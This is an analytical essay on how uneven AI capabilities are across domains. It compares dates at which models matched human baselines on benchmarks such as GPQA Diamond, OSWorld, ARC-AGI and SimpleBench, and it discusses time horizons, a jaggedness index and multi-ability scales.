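Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that questions like this have no right answer, because no existing measure of AI capability has units that represent equal amounts of ability. Counted in minutes, the upgrade from Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 293 minutes, to Opus 4.6, with one of 719, would be a bigger advance than all previous AI progress combined, which is a strange result. Counting in doublings avoids it. Another reason Lewis suggests for using doublings is that the time people need for a task seems to grow exponentially with its difficulty. But Lewis regards even the choice of doublings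 as partly a matter of taste, and thinks benchmark data can usually show which model is better but not by how much.

Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and 26 AI systems, and estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

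The difficulty curve comes from software tasks, and nobody has shown that it applies to computer use. If it did, about 60 to 70% of the doublings from either 1 or 2.5 minutes to 100 minutes would fall in the stretch where difficulty hardly rises, so the remaining gap in skill would be smaller than it looks.

Recent figures from OpenAI have the same ambiguity. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), their success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Measured in percentage points, the agents became slightly less even, because the gap between shorter and longer tasks grew from 10 to 11.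 Measured in odds (successes divided by failures), they became clearly more even, because the odds on the shorter tasks fell from 2.0 times those on the longer ones to 1.6 times.

### What parity dates miss after the crossing

A parity date is fixed once AI passes the human baseline, so it doesn't reflect later changes in AI's abilities. Morris and colleagues' jaggedness index is useful here because it covers performance both below and above that baseline.

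The index starts by putting every task on a human scale. For each task i, Morris and colleagues take the model's score xᵢ, subtract the human average μᵢ and divide by the human standard deviation σᵢ. They then cap the result at C standard deviations in either direction, so that one extreme score can't dominate:

z′ᵢ = max(−C, min(C, (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ))

The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of these values across N tasks, where z̄′ is their average:

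J = √[(1/N) × Σ(z′ᵢ − z̄′)²]

J is zero if the model is equally far above or below people on every task. With C set at 3, as in the paper's example, J can't exceed 3.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Gemini models and two tests, the 2025 AIME and the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. People averaged 6.24 on the AIME, with a standard deviation of 3.5, and 64.2% on the puzzles, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points.

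| Model | AIME score | z′ | ARC-AGI-1 score | z′ | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z′ values. It fell from 1.50 to 0.91 because the later model improved much more on the puzzles, where the earlier model was weak.

Gemini 3 Pro scores above the human average on both tests. If these were the only two domains and Gemini the only family of models, both parity dates would now be settled and the date spread could no longer change. J could still rise or fall. A successor with perfect scores on both tests would lower it to about 0.5, while one with a perfect mathematics score and the same puzzle score would raise it to about 1.0.

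The fall in J is weak evidence that AI is becoming more even, and Morris and colleagues offer it only to illustrate the method. AIME has 15 questions, so Gemini 2.5 Pro could gain at most half a standard deviation there, compared with 2.6 on the puzzles. A model that keeps improving will look more even on these two tests whether or not its underlying abilities become more even. The cap can also hide unevenness, since J would be zero if AI were 3 standard deviations above people at one task and 30 above them at another.

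### The argument that unevenness is temporary

People who take a shrinking date spread as a sign that unevenness will go away need four premises:

1. The domains on the list are representative of what people can do.
2. The shrinkage doesn't come from which benchmarks researchers publish and when.
3. The shrinkage reflects converging skill, and not just faster progress.
4. The convergence extends to domains where AI hasn't reached human level yet.

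Selection effects and missing domains make it hard to be confident in the argument's first two premises. A better list of benchmarks could fix those problems, but the argument would still depend on the other two premises.

The best argument that skills are converging is that developers can see their models' weaknesses and have good reason to work on them. Slightly improving a model that already excels at mathematics adds little, while fixing a bad weakness makes it useful for new kinds of work. There are signs of this in METR's November update, which included tasks that need judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's staff to grade. METR rated the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", according to Newsroom America. That is quick progress from a poor start, though METR's staff still didn't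 find any of the AI-designed tests useful.

Faster AI progress can shorten the gap between the dates even if the gap in skill stays the same, and there is independent evidence that progress has sped up. For the skill gap to narrow, AI must improve faster in its weak domains than in its strong ones, which METR's 2025 study didn't find. In that study, AI was improving about as fast at computer use as at software, and much more slowly at driving.

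The gap between benchmarks and real work may be widening too. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the tasks AI can reliably do inside AI companies are far shorter than METR's trend implies. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from the trend are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI observes internally and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Some of the difference could come from the extrapolation, or from employees giving agents harder work as the agents improve. But if the difference is real, AI is improving faster on benchmark-style tasks than on the work employees need done.

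Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, also give a theoretical argument that unevenness can persist. They treat training as a limited budget of adjustments to a model, each of which helps some abilities more than others, depending on what the training rewards. They prove that if some abilities keep getting a much larger share of the budget, the gains will be uneven, up to an error term. So making a model bigger without broadening what it is trained to do does not necessarily make its abilities more even.

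The proof assumes that an ability grows roughly in proportion to its share of the budget, so the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. The proof also concerns gains rather than levels, so if the weakest abilities got the largest share, uneven gains would make the model more even. Shu and Wei allow for this, since developers can add training objectives for neglected abilities, and training one ability can help related ones. In their theory, convergence therefore depends on what developers choose to train, which seems right.

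Even if skills are converging in the domains AI has already mastered, they may not be converging in the rest. The best evidence that they are comes from METR, which found exponential or faster growth in every domain where it could measure a horizon, and no sign of stagnation in any. METR concluded that even in domains where AI could replace people only for seconds or minutes, horizons might reach days or weeks within five years. A domain where AI does very badly today could therefore be only a few doublings behind.

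Computer use was the only domain in the study with short horizons, so METR said it didn't know whether such domains would see "catch-up growth or stagnation". It also suggested that inaccurate mouse clicks might explain some of the gap. The OSWorld paper attributed 75% of the failures it examined to such clicks, and better tools might fix them quickly, but this wouldn't explain why models also did badly on WebArena, where they can read a page's underlying text. On its page of current measurements, METR still says it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

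Toner's point about checkable answers is a more specific reason to expect slower progress in the remaining domains. Much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success. This method is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction. Models still did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, another of METR's judgment tasks. EconoTimes reports that even within OpenAI's research work, success rates in October ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

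Extending the convergence to domains AI hasn't mastered is the weakest step in the argument. Those domains have no parity dates, and the spread of dates in other domains doesn't show how far behind AI is in them or how fast it is catching up. If AI had to double its time horizon six times to match people in some domain, that would take two years at the pace METR found for software and computer use, but ten years at the pace it found for self-driving.

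## Benchmark parity dates from 2024 to 2026

The Dynabench charts stop in 2023, when AI was still behind people on tests such as BIG-Bench Hard. Since then AI has passed human scores on expert science questions, very hard mathematics, computer use and several kinds of puzzle. Six of these crossings can be dated fairly closely from published results, and all six fall between December 2024 and September 2026. The six crossings up to 2023 were spread over eight years, but most of the difference comes from comparing a short period with a long one.

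### What the AI Index compares

The main institutional successor to the Dynabench charts is a chart in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which compares AI with people on 11 benchmarks using results from 2012 to 2025. Four (ImageNet, SuperGLUE, SQuAD 2.0 and MMLU) were also among the twelve on the 2023 chart. The other seven are VQA, which asks questions about pictures; the competition mathematics sets MATH and AIME; the science test GPQA Diamond; MMMU, which has college-level questions that combine text with diagrams and tables; SWE-bench Verified; and OSWorld.

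This list is better balanced than the older chart. Only two of its 11 benchmarks test understanding of written English, compared with five of 12 on the older chart. Two require a model to repair software or operate a computer instead of just answering questions. But the list no longer includes speech or handwriting, and none of its benchmarks involves physical work, although the same chapter of the AI Index covers robots. Stanford HAI restricted the comparison to tasks with structured scoring.

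The chart is less useful for finding parity dates because it has only one value per benchmark per year, so it shows only the year in which models reached parity, and its scores stop in early 2026. For instance, Stanford HAI reports that the best models have passed the human score on MMLU, but not when. More exact dates have to come from leaderboards and company announcements, which often give conflicting dates.

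### Science and mathematics

Stanford HAI names OpenAI's o3 as the first model to beat the experts' 81.2% on GPQA Diamond, with 87.7% in late 2024. OpenAI released o3 only in April 2025, however. When Epoch AI ran the test itself, the first model above the line was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, which scored 84%. The released version of o3 scored 82%. The parity date is therefore either the end of 2024 or March 2025. (Gaps between a company's score and an outsider's are common. Epoch AI got 55% on the same test from a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for which Anthropic had reported 65%, and puts the difference down to test settings.)

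In mathematics, AI passed the human teams' combined score of 35% on FrontierMath in the second half of 2025. Epoch AI measured 25% for GPT-5, released in August 2025. GPT-5.2, released later that year, scored 40.7% on the first three tiers, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*. GPT-5.2 solved 18.8% of the problems in Tier 4, the hardest set, and GPT-6 Astra solved 98% in September 2026, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports.

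The FrontierMath date may be a little late. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI later corrected errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems, which raised scores across the board. A model older than GPT-5.2 might have passed 35% on the corrected problems. But the errors could have lowered the human teams' scores too, so it would be unfair to compare corrected AI scores with an uncorrected human score.

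### Computer use

OSWorld is the clearest case of a benchmark with several possible dates for reaching human-level performance. The test has 369 tasks on a real computer, such as editing files or moving data between programs. Computer science students solved about 72.4% of them, taking roughly two minutes on a typical task. The research group XLANG Lab released the test in April 2024 and a revised version in July 2025, as described in its *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). Developers still compare scores on the revised version with the students' 72.4%.

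| Date | System | Score | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | OSAgent | 76.3% | Its training included OSWorld tasks |
| December 2025 | Agent S3 | 72.6% | It makes ten attempts at each task |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.7% | It is not among the verified results |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% | Other systems had passed the line months earlier |

A small company, AGI, Inc., trained the first of these systems on hundreds of thousands of synthetic and OSWorld tasks. It isn't among the officially verified results in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). The earliest verified result above the human score is from Agent S3, a framework that combines Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. It beat the students by about a quarter of a point, less than one task out of 369. With Opus 4.5 and a single attempt at each task, it scored 66.0%.

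XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* sorts entries into general models, models specialised for computer use, and frameworks built around one or more models. If only general models count, Kimi K2.6 was the first verified entry to pass the human baseline, in April 2026. AlgeriaTech News' *The Model That Wants Your Mouse* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 72.7% and describes it as just below the human baseline, but it was just above. Stanford HAI still put AI about six points below the baseline in early 2026, although Agent S3 had already passed it.

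Whether a model passes the human score can also depend on a test setting. GPT-5.3-Codex first scored 64.7% on OSWorld-Verified, almost eight points below the students. When OpenAI later gave it screenshots at their original resolution, without changing its training, it scored 74.0%, which put it above them.

Frameworks are legitimate entries because users care whether the computer does the job, not how many models it uses. December 2025 is therefore a reasonable parity date. By August 2026, the best verified score was 90.2%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% without a framework.

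### Puzzles and trick questions

Whether AI has reached human level on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of visual puzzles that appeared in 2025, depends on which human score is used. The leaderboard lists people at 100%, but according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, the test's technical report implies a figure of about 53%. GPT-5.2 Pro (54.2%) and a refined version of Gemini 3 Pro (54.0%) narrowly passed 53% around the end of 2025. By February 2026 the best score had risen to 84.6%, but only a perfect score would match the leaderboard's human figure.

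The older ARC-AGI-1 has a similar pair of human scores, an average and a better-known 98% from one person who attempted all 100 private puzzles. AI moved quickly from the lower score to the higher. Gemini 3 Pro had passed the human average by November 2025. Kirgis notes in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (2026) that Gemini 3.1 Pro was near 100% by March 2026.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games with unexplained rules, and it measures how many actions a player needs compared with people. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a score of 99.9%, which Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called effectively human parity. That score depends on an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between steps. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which would not be parity. MindStudio points out that OpenAI's chart compared Astra with older models tested under less favourable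 conditions, so an earlier model with the same adapter might have come closer to parity than the chart suggests.

Many people don't finish these games either. For twelve of the games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, players completed every level in 68 of 151 plays (45%). A model that finishes all the games, using no more actions than successful players, is well ahead of the average player.

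SimpleBench is a multiple-choice test of common sense with many trick questions, such as how many ice cubes are left in a frying pan after three minutes. When it came out in autumn 2024, o1-preview scored 41.7% and people scored 83.7%. Claude Fable 5 came close to the human score with 81.9%. Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra Pro scored above it, with 86.6% and 86.5%, according to Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026).

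The human score comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each. If those 225 answers were independent, the margin of error would be almost five points, which is more than Fable 5.1's lead. Kirgis gives a lower human figure, about 75% for advanced high school students, and judged in March 2026 that the first models were already at roughly human level. Models could therefore have reached human level half a year before September.

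### The record up to December 2026

The table includes these six benchmarks and their human baselines, and adds seven more benchmarks. The ClockBench figures come from Illingworth, the *Humanity's Sixth Sense* figures from Elorian, and most of the other added figures from Stanford HAI. "Not reached" describes the status in the month shown, which may have changed since.

| Benchmark and domain | Released | Human baseline | First model above it, or best score | Parity date | Lag |
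|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Late 2023 | 81.2%, experts | o3, 87.7% | December 2024 | 1 year |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | November 2024 | 35%, teams combined | GPT-5.2, 40.7% | By December 2025 | 1 year |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 2025 | About 53% | Gemini 3 Pro (refined), 54.0%, or GPT-5.2 Pro, 54.2% | About December 2025 | Under 1 year |
| OSWorld (computer use) | April 2024 | 72.4%, students | Agent S3, 72.6% | December 2025 | 1.7 years |
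| SimpleBench (common sense) | Autumn 2024 | 83.7%, nine people | Claude Fable 5.1, 86.6% | September 2026 | 1.9 years |
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar games) | 2026 | Human number of actions | GPT-6 Astra, 99.9% | September 2026 | Under 1 year |
| LongBench v2 (long documents) | About the start of 2025 | 53.7%, experts with 15 minutes | Best model in the original paper, 57.7% | On or before release | 0 |
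| MMMU (questions with diagrams) | Late 2023 | 88.6%, best expert | 88.2%, February 2026 | Not reached | Over 2 years |
| GAIA (research assistance) | 2024 | 92% | 74.5%, September 2025 | Not reached | Over 1 year |
| Video-MMMU (learning from video) | January 2025 | 74.4%, experts | 66.0%, 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
| ClockBench (reading clocks) | September 2025 | 89.1%, five people | 66.7%, September 2026 | Not reached | Over 1 year |
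| *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (everyday scenes) | 2026 | 93.1% | 53.6%, October 2026 | Not reached | — |
| BEHAVIOR-1K (household tasks) | — | None given | 12.4%, 2025 | Not reached | — |

Some of these entries are probably out of date. AI was 0.4 points behind the best expert on MMMU in February 2026, and the best models were slightly below human level on SWE-bench Verified early that year. Much stronger models have come out since. The GAIA result is more than a year old.

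The parity date for Video-MMMU, a test that uses 300 educational videos, is unknown. Stanford HAI reports that no model had matched people on it by the end of 2025, but its chart doesn't show how the leading models of that year would have done. The entries from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and versions of Gemini 1.5, all from 2024, and the best score belongs to a small model called Keye-VL-1.5-8B. AI may well have passed people in 2025 without the chart showing it.

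AI was already ahead of the experts when LongBench v2 came out, so the benchmark's lag is zero. The results don't show how much earlier AI overtook the experts.

### How the spread has changed

The six dated crossings fall 0, 12, 12, 12, 21 and 21 months after December 2024. Their standard deviation is 7.1 months (0.6 years), compared with 2.5 years for the six crossings up to 2023.

The spread of the lags has changed even more. If the two lags of under a year count as six months each, the standard deviation is about half a year for the new benchmarks, compared with about seven years for the four older benchmarks with usable dates. The lags and the parity dates now have almost the same spread, mainly because researchers published the new benchmarks within about three years, while the older ones came out over two decades.

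These comparisons are unfair to the older period because crossings from 2024 to 2026 can't span more than three years, however uneven AI is. Parity dates scattered evenly over the nine years from 2015 to 2023 would have a standard deviation of about 2.6 years (nine divided by the square root of twelve), almost the same as the observed 2.5. Dates scattered evenly over three years would have a standard deviation of about 0.9 years. The observed 0.6 is somewhat lower, but six dates could easily fall that close together by chance, especially when two of them are known only as "around the end of 2025".

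The result also depends heavily on which benchmarks are in the calculation.

| Parity dates included | Range | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Six crossings up to 2023 | 8 years | 2.5 years |
| Six crossings from 2024 to 2026 | 1.8 years | 0.6 years |
| The 2024–2026 crossings without GPQA Diamond and SimpleBench | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| The 2024–2026 crossings plus three unsolved benchmarks, counted as December 2026 | At least 2 years | At least 0.6 years |
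| The same nine, if AI passes the three unsolved ones in December 2030 | 6 years | 2.4 years |
| All twelve crossings from 2015 to 2026 | 11 years | 3.8 years |

Removing the earliest domain and one of the two latest roughly halves the standard deviation. Removing ARC-AGI-3 as well would reduce it to zero, because the remaining three crossings all count as December 2025. A standard deviation of zero would not mean that AI is equally good at mathematics, puzzles and using a computer.

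The three unsolved benchmarks in the table are ClockBench, *Humanity's Sixth Sense* and BEHAVIOR-1K. Adding them to the six recorded crossings at today's date, the earliest possible, hardly changes the standard deviation, because the latest crossing was only three months ago. But if AI takes until the end of 2030 to match people at reading clocks, understanding everyday scenes and doing housework, the standard deviation will be 2.4 years, about the same as for the crossings up to 2023, and the apparent narrowing will disappear.

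(BEHAVIOR-1K has no human score here, so strictly it can't have a parity date. It is in the calculation because 12% is far below any plausible human score. Its latest results are also from 2025, and counting it as unsolved assumes that robots haven't caught up since.)

Pooling all twelve crossings makes AI look as if it is becoming less even, the opposite of what comparing the two periods suggests, because the range grows from eight years to eleven. This is no better as evidence. The range is always measured from the first crossing, in 2015, so it widens when AI reaches human level on another test after 2023.

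The choice of human baseline and harness adds further uncertainty. With the 100% line for ARC-AGI-2 and the standard harness for ARC-AGI-3, neither result in the table would count as a crossing, leaving only four crossings. Using Kirgis's lower human figure for SimpleBench would move that crossing to March 2026 or earlier. A shift of a few months matters much more here, where the standard deviation is seven months, than it does for dates spread over eight years.

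### What AI passed late or has not passed

The order in which AI reached human-level performance on these benchmarks is more informative than the spread of the dates. AI beat experts on graduate-level science questions at the end of 2024 but didn't beat nine ordinary people on trick questions until September 2026, even though both tests use text and multiple-choice answers. The late date for ARC-AGI-3 is less informative because the full test only came out in 2026.

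Two of the remaining weak spots are visual tasks that people do at a glance. When people misread a clock on ClockBench, they are typically off by about three minutes, while models are typically off by one to three hours. Errors that large suggest the model has misunderstood the clock, for example by confusing its hands. Stanford HAI describes a study in which researchers trained models on 5,000 artificial clock images. The models improved on familiar styles but still struggled with real photographs, distorted dials and thinner hands. When a model mixed up the hour and minute hands, it also got worse at judging which way they pointed.

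Physical work is further behind. BEHAVIOR-1K simulates 1,000 household activities that people said they would want a robot to do. The winning team in a 2025 contest completed 12.4% of the tasks. It scored 26% with partial credit, because its robot often finished only some of a task's steps.

These tasks are all hard to learn from text, and a mistake in one step tends to ruin the next. Stanford HAI sees the lack of training data as the biggest constraint on robots. A language model can learn from billions of existing pages, while each piece of robot data requires carrying out a task with a robot or in a detailed simulation. Training data may also be scarce for everyday vision, since people rarely write down what they notice without effort.

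AI has advanced faster on some physical tasks than on others. On RLBench, a simulated test of short tasks such as picking up and stacking objects, the best success rate rose from about 48% in 2022 to 89.4% in 2025. Waymo's driverless taxis were making around 450,000 trips a week by late 2025. Neither has a human baseline in the AI Index, so a list of parity dates leaves out some of the best evidence that AI can act in the physical world. AI seems to do better when physical tasks are shorter and more predictable. RLBench tasks are short, and driverless taxis work in chosen cities with mostly good weather, while a household robot has to do a long job in an unfamiliar home.

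Test design also contributes to the lag, since SimpleBench's questions were meant to be easy for people and hard for models. The lag is still informative, because developers had known about SimpleBench for almost two years before a model beat the human score.

### A workplace test with no crossing

Most of the benchmarks on which AI has reached human-level performance since 2023 have short, checkable answers. To test something closer to a job, Epoch AI gave models tasks that its own staff do, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of an employee. The first round had no clear winner, with Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaging 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

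In the next round, in November 2026, none of the six models tested met the standard on any task (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

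A model can average 82% and still pass none of the tasks, because it can do most of each task well and fall short on every one. Whether AI has a parity date therefore depends on which measure is used. Claude Fable 5.2 would have passed the bar in November 2026 if Epoch AI had set it at an average of 80%. The actual bar is work good enough for an employee to hand in, and AI has not reached it on any of the tasks.

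The bar also differs from an ordinary human baseline because it is based on what managers expect, not on a score that a group of employees achieved under the same conditions. A real employee might sometimes miss it. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre, so they would already have crossed a lower bar.

AI agents had done worse in the previous attempt, earlier in 2026. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, picked three tasks that required long-term planning, creativity and taste, and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get agents to do it. The agents failed all three, though Ho expected that to change before the end of the decade.

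Hong and colleagues say there is a gap between benchmark scores and results like these because benchmarks use easily graded tasks, some developers train models for the test, and some designers calibrate benchmarks against older models instead of people.

Clear instructions may matter as much as easy grading. GDPval, an OpenAI test of work from 44 occupations, requires real work products such as presentations, spreadsheets and hospital schedules. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 matched or beat professionals in 83% of comparisons in March 2026, up from 70.9% for GPT-5.2. By that measure, AI had caught up with people at office work months before it failed every task at Epoch AI. But GDPval specifies exactly what to produce, while an employee at Epoch AI often has to work out what is worth producing.

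## Parity dates on common ability scales

Every parity date so far has come from a single benchmark, so a faulty answer key, a weak human score or a change of harness can move it by months or years. Researchers can reduce this problem by estimating ability from many tests at once. They place groups of people on the same scale as the AI models and work out when the best model passes each group. Benchmarks where AI is still below human level also contribute to the estimate, because even a score of 30% is evidence of ability, and releasing a harder version of a test doesn't reset the parity date.

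The results depend on how many separate abilities the researchers assume. If they assume only one, the method can't detect unevenness at all.

### One number for each model

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which ranks new models as they come out, uses the same approach. The basic formula is

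score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope, α, sets how quickly the score rises as capability increases. It is higher when a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard than when they range from easy to very hard.

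For example, suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2. A model with a capability of 1 would score 12%, one with a capability of 2 would score 50%, and one with a capability of 3 would score 88%.

A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The method can still compare two models that never took the same test if other models link their tests. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the team set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test, to 0 and its slope to 1.

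People can go on the scale in the same way. Solving the formula for C gives

C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / α

where s is the group's score. A group that scored 81% on the benchmark in the example would have a capability of about 2.7.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, posted in March 2026, added several groups of people to the scale as if they were AI models. It then drew a straight line through the scores of the three best models over time and noted when the line reached each group's score.

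| Group | Capability | Date AI passes the group |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

A skilled generalist is someone with advanced education in another field, such as a PhD student in an unrelated subject. The first three groups are about one unit apart and their parity dates are 14 and 15 months apart, so the line rises by about 0.8 units a year. The dates are regularly spaced because the line is straight and the groups are evenly spaced.

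The forecast for top performers has a 95% range of May 2027 to March 2028, but it excludes uncertainty about how good top performers are. Their position is estimated from two scores, one from the best player on the image test GeoBench and one from an olympiad gold medallist in mathematics. In a later study, the lab counted the same medallist as a domain expert.

One reader objected that AI clearly hadn't overtaken average people or experts, because they still had jobs. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab replied that its claim covers only closed-ended benchmark tasks, on which real experts had scored lower than the leading models.

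A common scale gives a rate of progress, which a list of parity dates does not. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length before answering.

### Why a single scale hides unevenness

The dates in the table are for different groups of people, not different domains. Each test-taker has one capability number, and a test-taker with a higher number should score higher on every benchmark. AI would therefore overtake a given group of people in all domains on the same day, so the spread of dates across domains is zero by assumption.

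Real scores don't follow this pattern, because some tests are easy for people but hard for AI. The Policy Lab dealt with this by removing eight of the 38 benchmarks: ARC-AGI, TriviaQA, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, PIQA, SimpleBench, VPCT and WinoGrande.

When the lab left them in, the average human ranked above both the skilled generalist and the domain expert. This happened because average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are hard for AI, while the generalists had mostly taken hard science tests. The lab tried to correct this by assuming that generalists and experts would score 100% wherever average people scored above 90%. That moved most of the expert groups back above the average human, but the average human still ranked too high.

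Removing the eight benchmarks is reasonable for comparing people and AI on technical and scientific questions, which is how the lab describes its result. But it is a bad choice for measuring unevenness, because it discards many of the tests on which AI is weakest relative to people. On the lab's scale, AI passed the average human in December 2022. On SimpleBench, one of the discarded tests, it did not pass nine ordinary people until September 2026, almost four years later.

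A single number also doesn't capture differences between AI models. Ho and colleagues found that their formula predicted scores well on most benchmarks with plenty of data, but Claude models did better than predicted at repairing software and worse than predicted on GeoBench. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

Calculating the index separately for each domain works for comparing models. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* does this by keeping each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimating each model's capability from one domain's tests, such as mathematics. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude have scored higher in software and lower in mathematics than on the general index, though the mathematics gap had shrunk to within one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

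But Epoch AI warns that we can't use these numbers to tell whether AI is improving faster in mathematics or in software, because the method scales every domain to rise at the same pace as the general index. The numbers also compare models with one another, not with people. If every model read clocks badly, clock-reading tests would count as difficult, and no model would appear to have a weakness there.

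### Four abilities

In August 2026 the Policy Lab replaced the single capability with four. Each AI model and each group of people has a score on each ability, θ₁ to θ₄, and each benchmark has a weight for each ability, a₁ to a₄. The expected score is, in essence,

score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

where d is the benchmark's difficulty and g is the score from random guessing, such as 25% on a test with four options. A group of people can now be ahead of AI on one benchmark and behind on another, so the removed benchmarks could go back in.

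The lab didn't choose the abilities in advance. It let the computer find four that fitted the scores, then named each one after the benchmarks that depended on it most:

- scientific knowledge and reasoning (WMDP, GPQA and FrontierMath)
- agentic capabilities, meaning long tasks that a model works through by itself (the Remote Labor Index and SWE-Bench Pro, among others)
- fluid intelligence, or abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT)
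- older question-answering tests, such as OpenBookQA and BoolQ

The four-ability version predicted the lab's held-out scores much better than the single-ability version did, which is good evidence that one number isn't enough. The lab made no forecast for the older question-answering tests because nobody had run them on recent models.

In science, every model since 2023 was above every human group. In agentic work, the best models were reaching the level of the skilled generalist when the lab was writing, at the end of August. In abstract puzzles, they were also at about that level, and the lab expected them to reach the level of domain experts in spring 2027 and of top performers by mid-2028.

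These dates are enough to estimate the date spread for two groups. The science crossing has no exact date, so the table uses the end of 2023, the latest date that fits the lab's description. An earlier date would make both spreads larger. The lab expected AI to surpass a committee of domain experts at agentic work by mid-2027. A committee is at least as good as its members, so AI should surpass a single expert between September 2026 and mid-2027.

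| | Skilled generalist | Domain expert |
|---|---|---|
| Science | End of 2023 | End of 2023 |
| Agentic work | September 2026 | September 2026 to mid-2027 |
| Abstract puzzles | About September 2026 | Spring 2027 |
| Range | 2.7 years | 3.3 to 3.5 years |
| Standard deviation | 1.3 years | 1.4 to 1.6 years |

Both standard deviations are at least twice the 0.6-year standard deviation of the six benchmark crossings from 2024 to 2026. Those crossings all had to fall within three years, while the lab's method can include forecasts and doesn't depend on when researchers released each test.

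The somewhat wider spread for experts than for generalists isn't reliable, because it depends on the date used for science. AI passed experts on GPQA Diamond only in December 2024, and using that date would make the range for experts about 2.3 to 2.5 years, slightly less than for generalists. The lab's fit puts the science crossing earlier partly because experts did badly on other tests, such as WMDP Chemistry, where they scored 43.3% and the best model scored 80.9%. The lab points out that these tests reward remembering facts from a whole field more than doing science.

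### How much the four-ability dates can bear

The table of scores behind these results is 94% empty. On average, each AI model or group of people had taken only about six of the benchmarks, and many combinations of abilities could explain their scores. When the lab ran the calculation several times without further assumptions, the runs produced different sets of abilities.

It therefore added the assumptions that more expert groups are at least as good as less expert ones at everything, and that each new model in a family is likely, though not certain, to be better than the last. Where data are missing, the second assumption makes the results more likely to show steady progress.

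The ten runs then agreed on the four abilities but not on how good people are at them. Six runs gave the dates above. The other four fitted the scores about equally well, but put AI still below the average human at abstract puzzles and about to pass every human group at agentic work. The best models' positions hardly changed between runs, so the dates differ mainly because the estimates of human ability differ.

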